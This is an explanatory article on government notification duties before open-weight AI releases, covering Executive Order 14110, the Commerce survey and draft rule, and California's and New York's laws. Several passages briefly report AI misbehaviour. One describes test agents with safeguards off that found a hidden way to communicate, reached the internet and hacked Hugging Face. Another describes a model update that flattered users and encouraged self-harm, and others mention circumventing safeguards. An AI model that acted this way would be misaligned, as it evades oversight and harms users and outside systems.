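# Pre-release notification duties as advance warning of open-weight AI releases

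## What is advance notice of a model release, and why does it matter for open weights?

Advance notice of a model release is information that an AI developer gives a government about a new model before the public can use it. Some laws require it, and some government programs invite it. It is meant to give officials time to test the model, ask the developer for changes, or prepare the people misuse would hurt. That time matters most when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because nobody can take them back once they are published.

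### Weights, hosting and compute

A model's weights are the numbers that make it work, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's answers. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone who has those files can copy them, run the model and alter it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

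In a hosted release, users reach a model through a website or a programming interface, and the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents. In an open-weight release, anyone may download the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a wider range, from models no outsider can access to models published with all their training data and code. They also point out that most of what people call "open source" AI is only open-weight, since the developers keep the training code and data private. To a government that wants warning, publication of the weights matters most. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, treat publication of the weights alone as an open release.

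A notification law also needs a rule for which models it covers, and US lawmakers have usually based that rule on the amount of computation used in training. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The duty applies to models trained with more than a set amount, called the compute threshold, which is usually 10^26 FLOP in US law. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

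Compute is useful because a developer can estimate it before training has finished, when there is no model to test yet. But it measures the resources used in training, and the same amount can produce models with quite different capabilities. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised using numbers of this kind only as a first filter. It gave an example based on model size, in which Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks.

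### Why the timing differs

In June 2026 a US government order led the American company Anthropic to suspend its hosted model Fable 5 three days after release. This was possible without a notice period because the weights had never left the company's control. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the export-control order, which arrived on 12 June, barred foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was concerned about a technique for getting around the model's safeguards. The company trained a new filter that by its own account blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. Fortune (2026) also reported the restoration, with confirmation from the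 Commerce Secretary.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI returned its hosted GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

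Copies of open weights spread quickly. Moonshot AI released the Kimi K3 weights late on 27 July 2026. Li (2026), in *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3*, reported that nearly 3,700 developers were waiting half an hour before the release, and that the hosting companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks all announced support on the first day. The number of developers waiting doesn't show how many downloaded the weights, and some of the hosts may well have prepared in advance. Still, once several unrelated companies can serve a model from their own machines, its maker can no longer switch it off.

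A government can still limit access to a model after its weights are published. Bengio and colleagues note that Hugging Face and GitHub can take files down, which hinders casual users, though a determined person can find a copy that someone else has kept. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a US ban could also bind the cloud companies whose servers most people would need to run a large model. The size of Kimi K3 supports his point, since it needs a powerful multi-processor server, which few people own. But these measures only make a model harder to get. They do not patch existing copies, and Bengio and colleagues add that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Safeguards are also weaker, since a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on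 chosen examples.

### Why governments wanted early notice

NTIA gave the reasoning in its 2024 advice on models with widely available weights, written while Executive Order 14110 was in force. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out restrictions permanently. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence about capabilities and risks, evaluate it against preset thresholds, and act if a model crossed them. The argument for doing this early rests on the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Restrictions work best before the capability reaches an open-weight model, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove from circulation. NTIA therefore wanted criteria for choosing which models to test before their weights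 are released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months, and Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year.

People disagree about whether open weights add enough risk to justify special duties. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Skeptics can point to an independent British test, described in The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, in which Kimi K3's cyber abilities fell far behind those of frontier models. They can also point out that open weights let academics study a model from the inside, hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and small firms build on work they could never afford. According to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to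 download*, about 50 companies had backed a letter against sweeping US restrictions within a day or so of its publication in July 2026. Those who favor special duties can point to harm that has already occurred. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Open models can also come close to closed ones in dangerous knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's own testing from August 2025, in which gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable alone. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, rejects the idea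 that openness should excuse a developer from duties that bind everyone else. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further and argues that a developer who cannot release a model safely should not release it at all.

Much of the argument against special duties is really an argument against bans. A duty to notify the government still lets the developer publish, so it needs less evidence to justify it than a ban does. But a duty to wait delays a developer in a fast market, and the paperwork burdens a small lab more than a large one.

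### Five duties that people confuse

News reports and even legislators use "reporting" for at least five different things.

| Duty | Who receives the information | When | May the developer release before the government responds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public transparency report | Anyone | Often on the day of release | Yes |
| Confidential notice | A government office | Before or at release, depending on the law | Yes |
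| Incident report | A government office | After something has gone wrong | Yes |
| Notice with a standstill | A government office | A set period before release | Only when the period has run out |
| Prior approval | An office with power to refuse | Before release | No |

A public transparency report describes the model and the tests that the developer ran. It is useful to researchers and customers, but if it is published together with the weights, officials learn of the release when everyone else does. A confidential notice to officials can include details that would be dangerous to publish, such as how far the model got in a test on biological weapons. Unless the law requires a longer wait, the developer can release the weights the morning after sending the notice.

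Unlike advance notice, an incident report follows an event, such as a model breaking out of a test environment or a user doing serious damage with one. If the event happens while the model is still inside the company or available only as a hosted service, the report may reach officials before the company releases the weights. That would be luck, because nothing ties the report to the release date.

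A standstill is a period after notice during which the developer may not release the model. If the government has not responded by the end of that period, the developer may go ahead, whereas under prior approval it would have to keep waiting. NTIA listed pre-release licensing, a form of prior approval, among the options a government might one day need. It cautioned that such access restrictions would burden open-weight developers heavily and should require significant evidence of risk.

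Developers can also give advance warning voluntarily, though a voluntary promise covers only the companies that make it. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so they could run their own evaluations before broad release. Evaluators may learn more from a week with the model than from any written notice.

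### When does notice amount to warning?

A duty gives a government warning of an open-weight release only if four conditions hold:

1. It covers the model. A compute threshold, a revenue test or the developer's location can each leave a model out.
2. The information arrives early, which means before the weights are public and with enough time left to use it.
3. The information is enough to judge the risk.
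4. It reaches someone able to act, either an office with powers of its own or one that can quickly get hold of an office that has them.

The third condition is stricter for open weights than for a hosted model. The developer has to state in the notice that it intends to publish the weights, since that changes what evaluators must look for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires studying the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Tests of the model with its safeguards on do not measure that harm. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that the capability level that triggers extra caution should be lower for an open-weight release than for a closed one, because the developer will have few controls left after releasing the weights.

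The second condition comes down to arithmetic:

usable margin = (release date − notice date) − (time to gain access + time to evaluate + time to decide + time to act)

The first bracket is the notice window, in which the release date means the day the weights become public. The second is the time the government needs. Gaining access means giving evaluators the model or a good enough connection to it. Acting may mean persuading the developer to delay, issuing an order where the law allows one, or getting vulnerable software patched.

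In a hypothetical case, a developer notifies an agency on 1 March that it will publish a model's weights on 31 March, so the notice window is 30 days. The agency needs 4 days to gain access, 10 to evaluate the model, 3 to decide and 5 to act, for a total of 22 days. This leaves a margin of 8 days.

If the notice instead arrives on 24 March and everything else stays the same, the window is 7 days and the margin is 7 − 22 = −15, so the agency finishes its work fifteen days after the weights become public. The developer could then withdraw or repair a hosted model, but anyone who copied open weights during those fifteen days can keep using them for as long as they like. The late notice still has some value, because with notice on release day the agency would finish 22 days after publication. The seven days gained might let a hospital or a bank fix its systems sooner, but they would not give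 anyone a chance to stop the release.

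## What did Executive Order 14110 make companies report?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the US government on their most powerful AI models during training, and even while planning to train them. Companies had to file the same reports whether they intended to keep a model private or publish its weights, and the first report could arrive months before there was a model to release.

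Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing a potential "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one. The order defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, is useful in many contexts, and performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

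This definition suited open-weight models. A model qualified if someone could easily modify it to reach the dangerous level of performance, even if the developer had added safeguards. This matters for open weights because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

### Training, weights and tests

Companies had to describe any ongoing or planned work on such a model, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. Because this covered planned work, Commerce could learn about a model before it existed.

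Out of concern about theft, the order made companies report who owned and possessed their model weights and what physical and digital security protected them. A company about to publish its weights could have answered truthfully by describing its current security, without mentioning that publication would make that security pointless a few months later.

On testing, companies had to report how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker and look for flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards body inside the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on a short list of dangers:

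- making it easier for non-state actors to develop or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication, meaning that the model copies or spreads itself.

Companies also had to describe what they had done to make the model safer. This interim duty covered only tests that a company had conducted, so a company that had never tested for a danger had no result to report. Section 4.2(a) also did not give officials access to the model itself, so they would have had to judge it from the developer's account.

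### Thresholds for models and computing clusters

The order left Commerce to define which models and computers were large enough to report, and set interim thresholds until it did. The threshold for most models was 10^26 operations in training. It was a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Those models are often far smaller than general language models, so the higher threshold would probably not have covered them.

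The interim rule applied to any model that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount, although the reporting duty also covered planned training. Read literally, the past tense would exclude a training run that had not yet crossed the threshold. Commerce later addressed this in its draft regulation, under which a plan to train such a model would trigger the duty.

Section 4.2(a)(ii) separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster here means a set of machines networked closely enough to train one model together. The interim definition covered clusters in a single data center with networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

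At that maximum, a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or a little under 12 days. Real training is slower. At 40% of its theoretical speed, the cluster would need about 29 days. A cluster half the size would need about 58 days at the same efficiency, and its owner would not have to report it. Commerce could therefore learn from cluster reports who was able to train a very large model, but the reports would not have revealed every large run, and they included nothing about what the owner would do with the weights.

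### The survey of January 2024

Commerce began with a mandatory survey. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls and surveys defense industries, issued the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. BIS later described the survey in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes the recipients as "select companies".

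Describing the survey at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to inform Commerce "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data, as quoted in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) describes the duty more narrowly and accurately, as applying to models trained with a significant amount of computing power. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) lists compulsory reports from developers, "especially AI safety test results", among the actions agencies had completed by 29 January.

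According to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, connected the survey with release, telling the Associated Press that agencies wanted to know AI systems were safe before the public got them. The confidential notices gave agencies only part of what they would need for that, because Section 4.2 contains no waiting period and no power to refuse a release.

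The companies' answers are secret because the law behind the survey bars officials from disclosing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. Outsiders therefore can't check whether any company mentioned a planned open-weight release.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order required information "on an ongoing basis", but a single survey records what companies know and plan at one moment. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a regulation to collect the information every quarter. Its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called the January questionnaire a "pilot survey".

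Under the draft, notifications would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. By each date, a company would have to email BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within the next six months. A notification on 15 April, for example, would list any such activity planned until 15 October.

The email could be short because the company would provide most of the information later. BIS would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. It would have 14 days to resubmit answers that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to respond to a request for clarification, though it could ask for more time to clarify. The draft set no deadline for BIS to send its questions. A company whose large projects had ended would still have to confirm for seven quarters that it had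 nothing to report.

These duties applied to a "covered U.S. person", which meant:

- a US citizen or lawful permanent resident;
- an entity organized under US law, including its foreign branches;
- any individual located in the United States.

Universities and research centers also counted as companies. A US company could not avoid the duty by training its model at a London branch. But the definition excluded a Chinese company operating in China through a Chinese entity, even if Americans could download its weights. A separate planned duty was to require US cloud providers to report some foreign training.

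BIS also adjusted the technical definitions. It dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data center and raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It left biological models to a separate survey. It specified that a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, counts as two operations. A developer that counted the pair as one would record a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 0.8 × 10^26, and could wrongly believe it was below the reporting threshold.

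In the Federal Register notice, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. BIS also noted that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", including open-weight ones, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

### What the government would have known, and when

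Suppose the draft had become law, and a US developer decided in March to train a model above the threshold. The developer trains it from 1 June to 30 September, runs red-team tests in October, and publishes the weights on 15 November. BIS sends its questions a week after each notification, and the developer takes all 30 days to answer.

| Date | Event | What BIS learns |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | First notification | The developer plans a run above 10^26 operations before 15 October |
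| 22 May | First answers due | Training plans, security measures, who will hold the weights |
| 1 June | Training begins | Nothing new |
| 15 July | Second notification | The run is under way |
| 21 August | Second answers due | Changes to the plans, and any early test results |
| 30 September | Training ends | Nothing until the next quarterly date |
| 15 October | Third notification | Training took place during the past quarter |
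| 15 November | Developer publishes the weights | The release, at the same time as everyone else |
| 21 November | Third answers due | Results of the October red-team tests |

The first notice arrives 214 days before publication, compared with 30 days in the earlier hypothetical case. However, the developer can submit the red-team results, which an official would most want to see, six days after publication without breaking any rule. BIS could prevent this by asking for them sooner, but only if it knew that publication was coming.

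Most of the 214 days also pass before training ends, which leaves 46 days until publication. An agency that began examining the model when training ended on 30 September and needed 22 days, as in the earlier example, would finish 24 days before publication. But it would have to know the release date and persuade the developer to give it access, and the draft did not require the developer to provide either.

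A developer that trained a model quickly could release it without giving advance notice. If it decided on 16 April to train a model and started at once, its next notification would be due on 15 July. With 15,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, the run would reach 10^26 operations in about 77 days, on 2 July. The developer could then publish the model on 10 July, five days before the notification was due. This would be unusual, since companies normally plan runs of that size and buy the chips well ahead, and a developer that already had the plan on 15 April and left it out of its notification would have broken the rule. A duty to notify within a few days of the decision to train would have prevented this.

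Requiring notice when a company trains a model, rather than when it releases one, gives officials more warning. A developer can decide to release a finished model in an afternoon, but training one with more than 10^26 operations takes weeks or months, during which officials can ask questions. The requirement also covers models that a company never means to publish but whose weights a thief might. But early notices contain little information about danger, because nobody has tested the model yet, and many concern models whose weights will never leave the company. Officials would have to work out which notices were early warnings of an open-weight release.

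### Did a company have to declare an open release?

Section 4.2(a) did not expressly require a company to report that it intended to publish a model's weights, and BIS did not add such a requirement in its draft. The topics BIS's questions had to cover closely followed the order and did not include a release date, license, or method of distribution.

BIS could still have asked about plans to publish a model's weights. The draft allowed questions beyond the listed subjects, and one of those subjects was a catch-all for "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". Publishing the weights of a model that helps people build biological weapons would surely fit. A company might also have disclosed its plans when asked who possessed the weights, if it took the question to include future possession. Once asked, the company would have had to reply within 30 days. But using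 this power to learn of a release in advance depended on an official thinking to ask and the company having already decided to publish.

BIS's stated reasons for the rule help explain the omission. BIS wanted to know how many US companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military suppliers, and what adversaries might do with them. Only the last reason bears directly on open weights, and there BIS wrote of preventing "theft or misuse", treating the weights as something companies would want to keep.

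### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

BIS framed the rule around military supply partly because of its legal basis. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted within days of the signing that section 4.2 rested mainly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president speed up and expand supplies for national defense.

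The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, argued that the order went beyond the Act's text and history. It said the Act exists to boost production, build stockpiles and secure priority for tangible goods, and that collecting information about AI models has no connection with those goals.

The main defense came from Commerce. Section 705 of the Act allows the president to obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and expressly mentions studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. The Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. BIS argued that makers of missile launchers, surveillance satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know which models were coming and whether it could rely on them.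 Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, presented the rule as a continuation of the bureau's long history of surveying defense industries.

Section 705 answers part of the criticism, since it plainly gives the president power to gather information. But that power must serve the administration or enforcement of the Act, so the argument depends on how closely a given question relates to defense supply. A survey of who is building large models and on which computers looks much like other industry studies. A permanent quarterly duty to hand over the results of biological-weapons tests on a consumer chatbot is harder to describe as an industry study. BIS replied that the defense industry must prepare for enemies who use these models. That is plausible, but the same reasoning would justify requiring reports on almost any dangerous technology.

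The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, supported the rule but wanted it to go further. Its comment, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), asked BIS to expand the quarterly reports to give a truer picture of red-team results and safety practices. It also proposed a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of chips. The channel could have helped with open-weight releases in particular, because employees may know of a planned publication before the company reports it.

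Even on Commerce's reading, section 705 is a power to obtain information. Commerce could have used it to ask developers about their release plans, but ordering a 30-day standstill on releasing weights would go well beyond collecting a report.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and almost a year after the first survey went out. BIS had taken comments on the draft rule until 11 October 2024 and does not seem to have finished it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still described the rule as not finalized, based on a copy from mid-November 2024. The Commerce Department's entries in the *Regulatory Reform Report*, a government list of regulatory and deregulatory actions completed in fiscal year 2025, also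 omit it. That is weak evidence, since an agency can abandon a proposal without completing any action on it. But the revocation removed part of the legal authority the draft cited, Executive Order 14110 itself.

The revocation left in place the Defense Production Act and the 2012 executive order that delegates the president's survey power to Commerce. In principle, BIS could send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new order on AI, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. This time it could ask whether and when they plan to publish their models' weights.

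## What do California, New York and Illinois learn before weights are published?

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, three states enacted laws: California's SB 53 in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. None guarantees officials even one day's warning before a developer publishes a model's weights. All three require a public report on each new model, but the developer may post it at the same time as the weights. The laws also require the largest developers to send a state office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A summary may happen to arrive weeks before a release.

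The laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. An open-weight developer below those thresholds has few or no duties to the states under these laws.

### Is publishing weights "deploying" a model?

SB 53's public report is due when a developer deploys a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying as giving someone outside the company access to a frontier model for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights allows all four, since anyone who downloads them has a copy to run, fine-tune or build into another program. The definition fits an open-weight release better than a hosted one, in which customers use the model but never receive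 a copy.

SB 53 makes an exception when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can give its weights to a testing firm or a government laboratory months before release without publishing anything. It could hardly use the exception for a public download by calling it a research preview, because people can use published weights for any purpose.

Early access for hosting companies, several of which offered Kimi K3 on its first day, is a harder case. If a developer covered by SB 53 gave a host the weights a week before the public release, the host would be a third party receiving the model for use. On a plain reading, that is deployment, so the public report would be due then. The developer could argue that the host was only testing the model, and SB 53 sets no threshold for how much testing makes evaluation the main purpose.

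### The public report can come out with the weights

A developer must publish its transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) interprets this as by the time of deployment. The legal minimum is therefore zero days of advance notice, while the agency in the earlier example needed 22.

Every frontier developer has to publish a report, whatever its revenue. The basic version gives:

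- the developer's website and a way to contact the company;
- the release date;
- the languages and types of output the model supports;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use.

The disclosures above do not describe a model's dangers. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

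SB 53 does not require the developer to say in its report how it will distribute the model, or that it will publish the weights. An open license might, however, appear among the conditions on use. The gap matters most when a hosted release comes first. Suppose a developer offers a model through its website on 1 June and publishes the weights on 1 July. It must report by 1 June, but it could argue that the July release needs no second report because the model is neither new nor modified. Officials would have had a month to study the model without knowing that the weights were coming. They might have tested only the hosted version, with its safeguards on, and found it safe enough.

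Developers may also redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state when they release the model.

SB 53 imposes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only on large frontier developers. A smaller lab that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model and publishes the weights without a transparency report breaks the law but cannot be fined under it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers deliberately amended the bill to require a less detailed report from developers with annual revenue below $500 million.

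A large developer could choose to give California more notice. SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model, and penalizes it for not following that framework. If a company wrote into its framework that it would tell the state 30 days before publishing any weights, the Attorney General could enforce the promise. But the company could also withdraw the promise. SB 53 gives developers 30 days after changing a framework to publish the new version with a justification, so on the wording of the law a company could drop the promise on 1 May, publish weights on 2 May, and reveal the change on 31 May.

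### Confidential summaries may arrive earlier

SB 53's best chance of early warning comes from a reporting duty on internal use, which is not tied to release. A large frontier developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. Companies often use a new model for their own coding and research before selling it, so these summaries can cover models that the public has never heard of.

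*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) gives a recent reason to want them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face.

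The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and gives to Cal OES in writing. Suppose a developer files on 1 April and starts using a new model internally on 10 April. It then publishes the weights on 1 June, a month before it files again on 1 July.

The April summary omits the model because the developer was not yet using it. The July summary can include it, but arrives 30 days after publication. By then the developer has used the model for 82 days, 52 of them before the release, without missing a deadline. If the developer had started using the model on 25 March and assessed the risk within the week, the April summary could have reached Cal OES 61 days before publication.

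Suppose that filings come every 91 days, that a developer always uses a model internally for 52 days before publishing it, and that the start of internal use is unrelated to the filing calendar. A filing then falls between the start of internal use and publication in 52 out of 91 cases, or about 57%. The agency in the example needs the filing at least 22 days before publication, so the filing must fall within the first 30 of those 52 days. The chance of that is 30/91, or about 33%. The agency could count on enough time only if the developer used every model internally for at least 91 + 22 = 113 days before release.

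Even those figures overstate the advance warning, because the developer knows the filing dates, chooses the release date, and could publish the weights shortly before a summary is due. The duty is also to summarize assessments, so a developer that has not yet assessed the new model has nothing to summarize.

Even a summary that arrives before the weights are published may not cover the risks of publishing them. It covers risk from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight while working on its systems. It could truthfully leave out what other people could do with the weights after removing the safeguards. SB 53 also doesn't require the summary to include a release date or indicate whether the weights will be public. For an official who reads it closely, the summary may be useful mainly as evidence that a new model exists.

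Cal OES would then have to ask the developer about its plans. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have given companies 30 days to answer such questions, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no similar power.

### How New York weakened its bill

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the safety protocol that a developer would have had to publish before deployment, including detailed procedures for testing that risk. The tests had to cover what might happen if someone modified the model, ran it with more computing power or combined it with other software. Anyone with the weights can do all of this, so the bill required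 much of the information an evaluator would want before an open-weight release.

According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division see the unredacted protocol.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the act with one modeled on SB 53.

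The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets out the new version as Article 44-B of the General Business Law. This version does not require testing or audits or bar risky deployment, and it drops a clause on distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output. The amendments also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

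The June bill would not have given the state earlier notice, because it did not require developers to announce a release date. But it would have made notice more useful, because an Attorney General who learned of a plan to publish dangerous weights could have argued that the release itself would be illegal. Hochul's objection has some force here, since the bill never defined how much risk was unreasonable and the developer would have been the first to judge. The amendments could have defined unreasonable risk more closely, but they removed the rule instead.

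### What New York will receive

New York's transparency report follows California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the reports and frameworks under the two laws identical, although Article 44-B requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while SB 53 requires it to describe only how it approaches them. As in California, the report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment.

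New York's confidential filings will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also register with DIGIT. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026. The deadline is 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect.

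A developer registers by filing a disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what it must include: the company's names, its principal address and New York offices, its major owners, and three people officials can contact. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if a material detail changes or a model changes owners. Publishing weights under an open license would not normally trigger a renewal, because the license lets others use the model without owning it.

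No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This requirement applies to the company rather than to each model, so a developer that registers in December can publish several models the next year without telling DIGIT about any of them in advance. DIGIT can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than a thousandth of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

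The contact list may be the most useful part, because an official who hears a rumor that weights are about to be published will know whom to call. The contacts are responsible for receiving inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies, though the law sets no deadline for a reply.

New York also requires summaries of internal-use risk, but on a slower timetable. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that they are due to the Department of Financial Services within 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. In the example, internal use began on 10 April, in the second quarter, so the developer could wait until 30 July, 59 days after the weights became public, to mention the model to New York.

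If developers use the full 30 days, the first summary arrives 30 to 121 days after internal use begins, depending on when in the quarter it starts. If publication follows 52 days of internal use, the chance that DIGIT hears of the model before then falls to 22/91, or about 24%, and DIGIT would almost never have the 22 days it needs. New York has an advantage over California in that a developer needs DIGIT's agreement to use a different schedule, so DIGIT could insist on a summary before each release in return for fewer routine filings.

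DIGIT could also write a rule, since Article 44-B lets it adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. A regulation might, for example, require a large developer to notify DIGIT 30 days before publishing weights. Developers would probably object that the legislature already chose the deadline by allowing reports at the moment of deployment. DIGIT could answer that this deadline governs the public report, not a confidential notice. Either way, the power would let DIGIT require information but not delay a release.

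DIGIT is also very new. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, with more to follow. Department staff with technology and cybersecurity experience were already working on the law. The state has also launched a research center at Binghamton University, which The Paypers says will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. Article 44-B does not give the center or DIGIT the right to test an unreleased model. The center can download and test the weights without permission once they are public, but by then it is too late to prevent the release.

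Hochul is considering additions to the law. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) mentions emergency shutdown mechanisms that could isolate or turn off an advanced model acting out of control. These mechanisms would work only for hosted models.

### Incident reports

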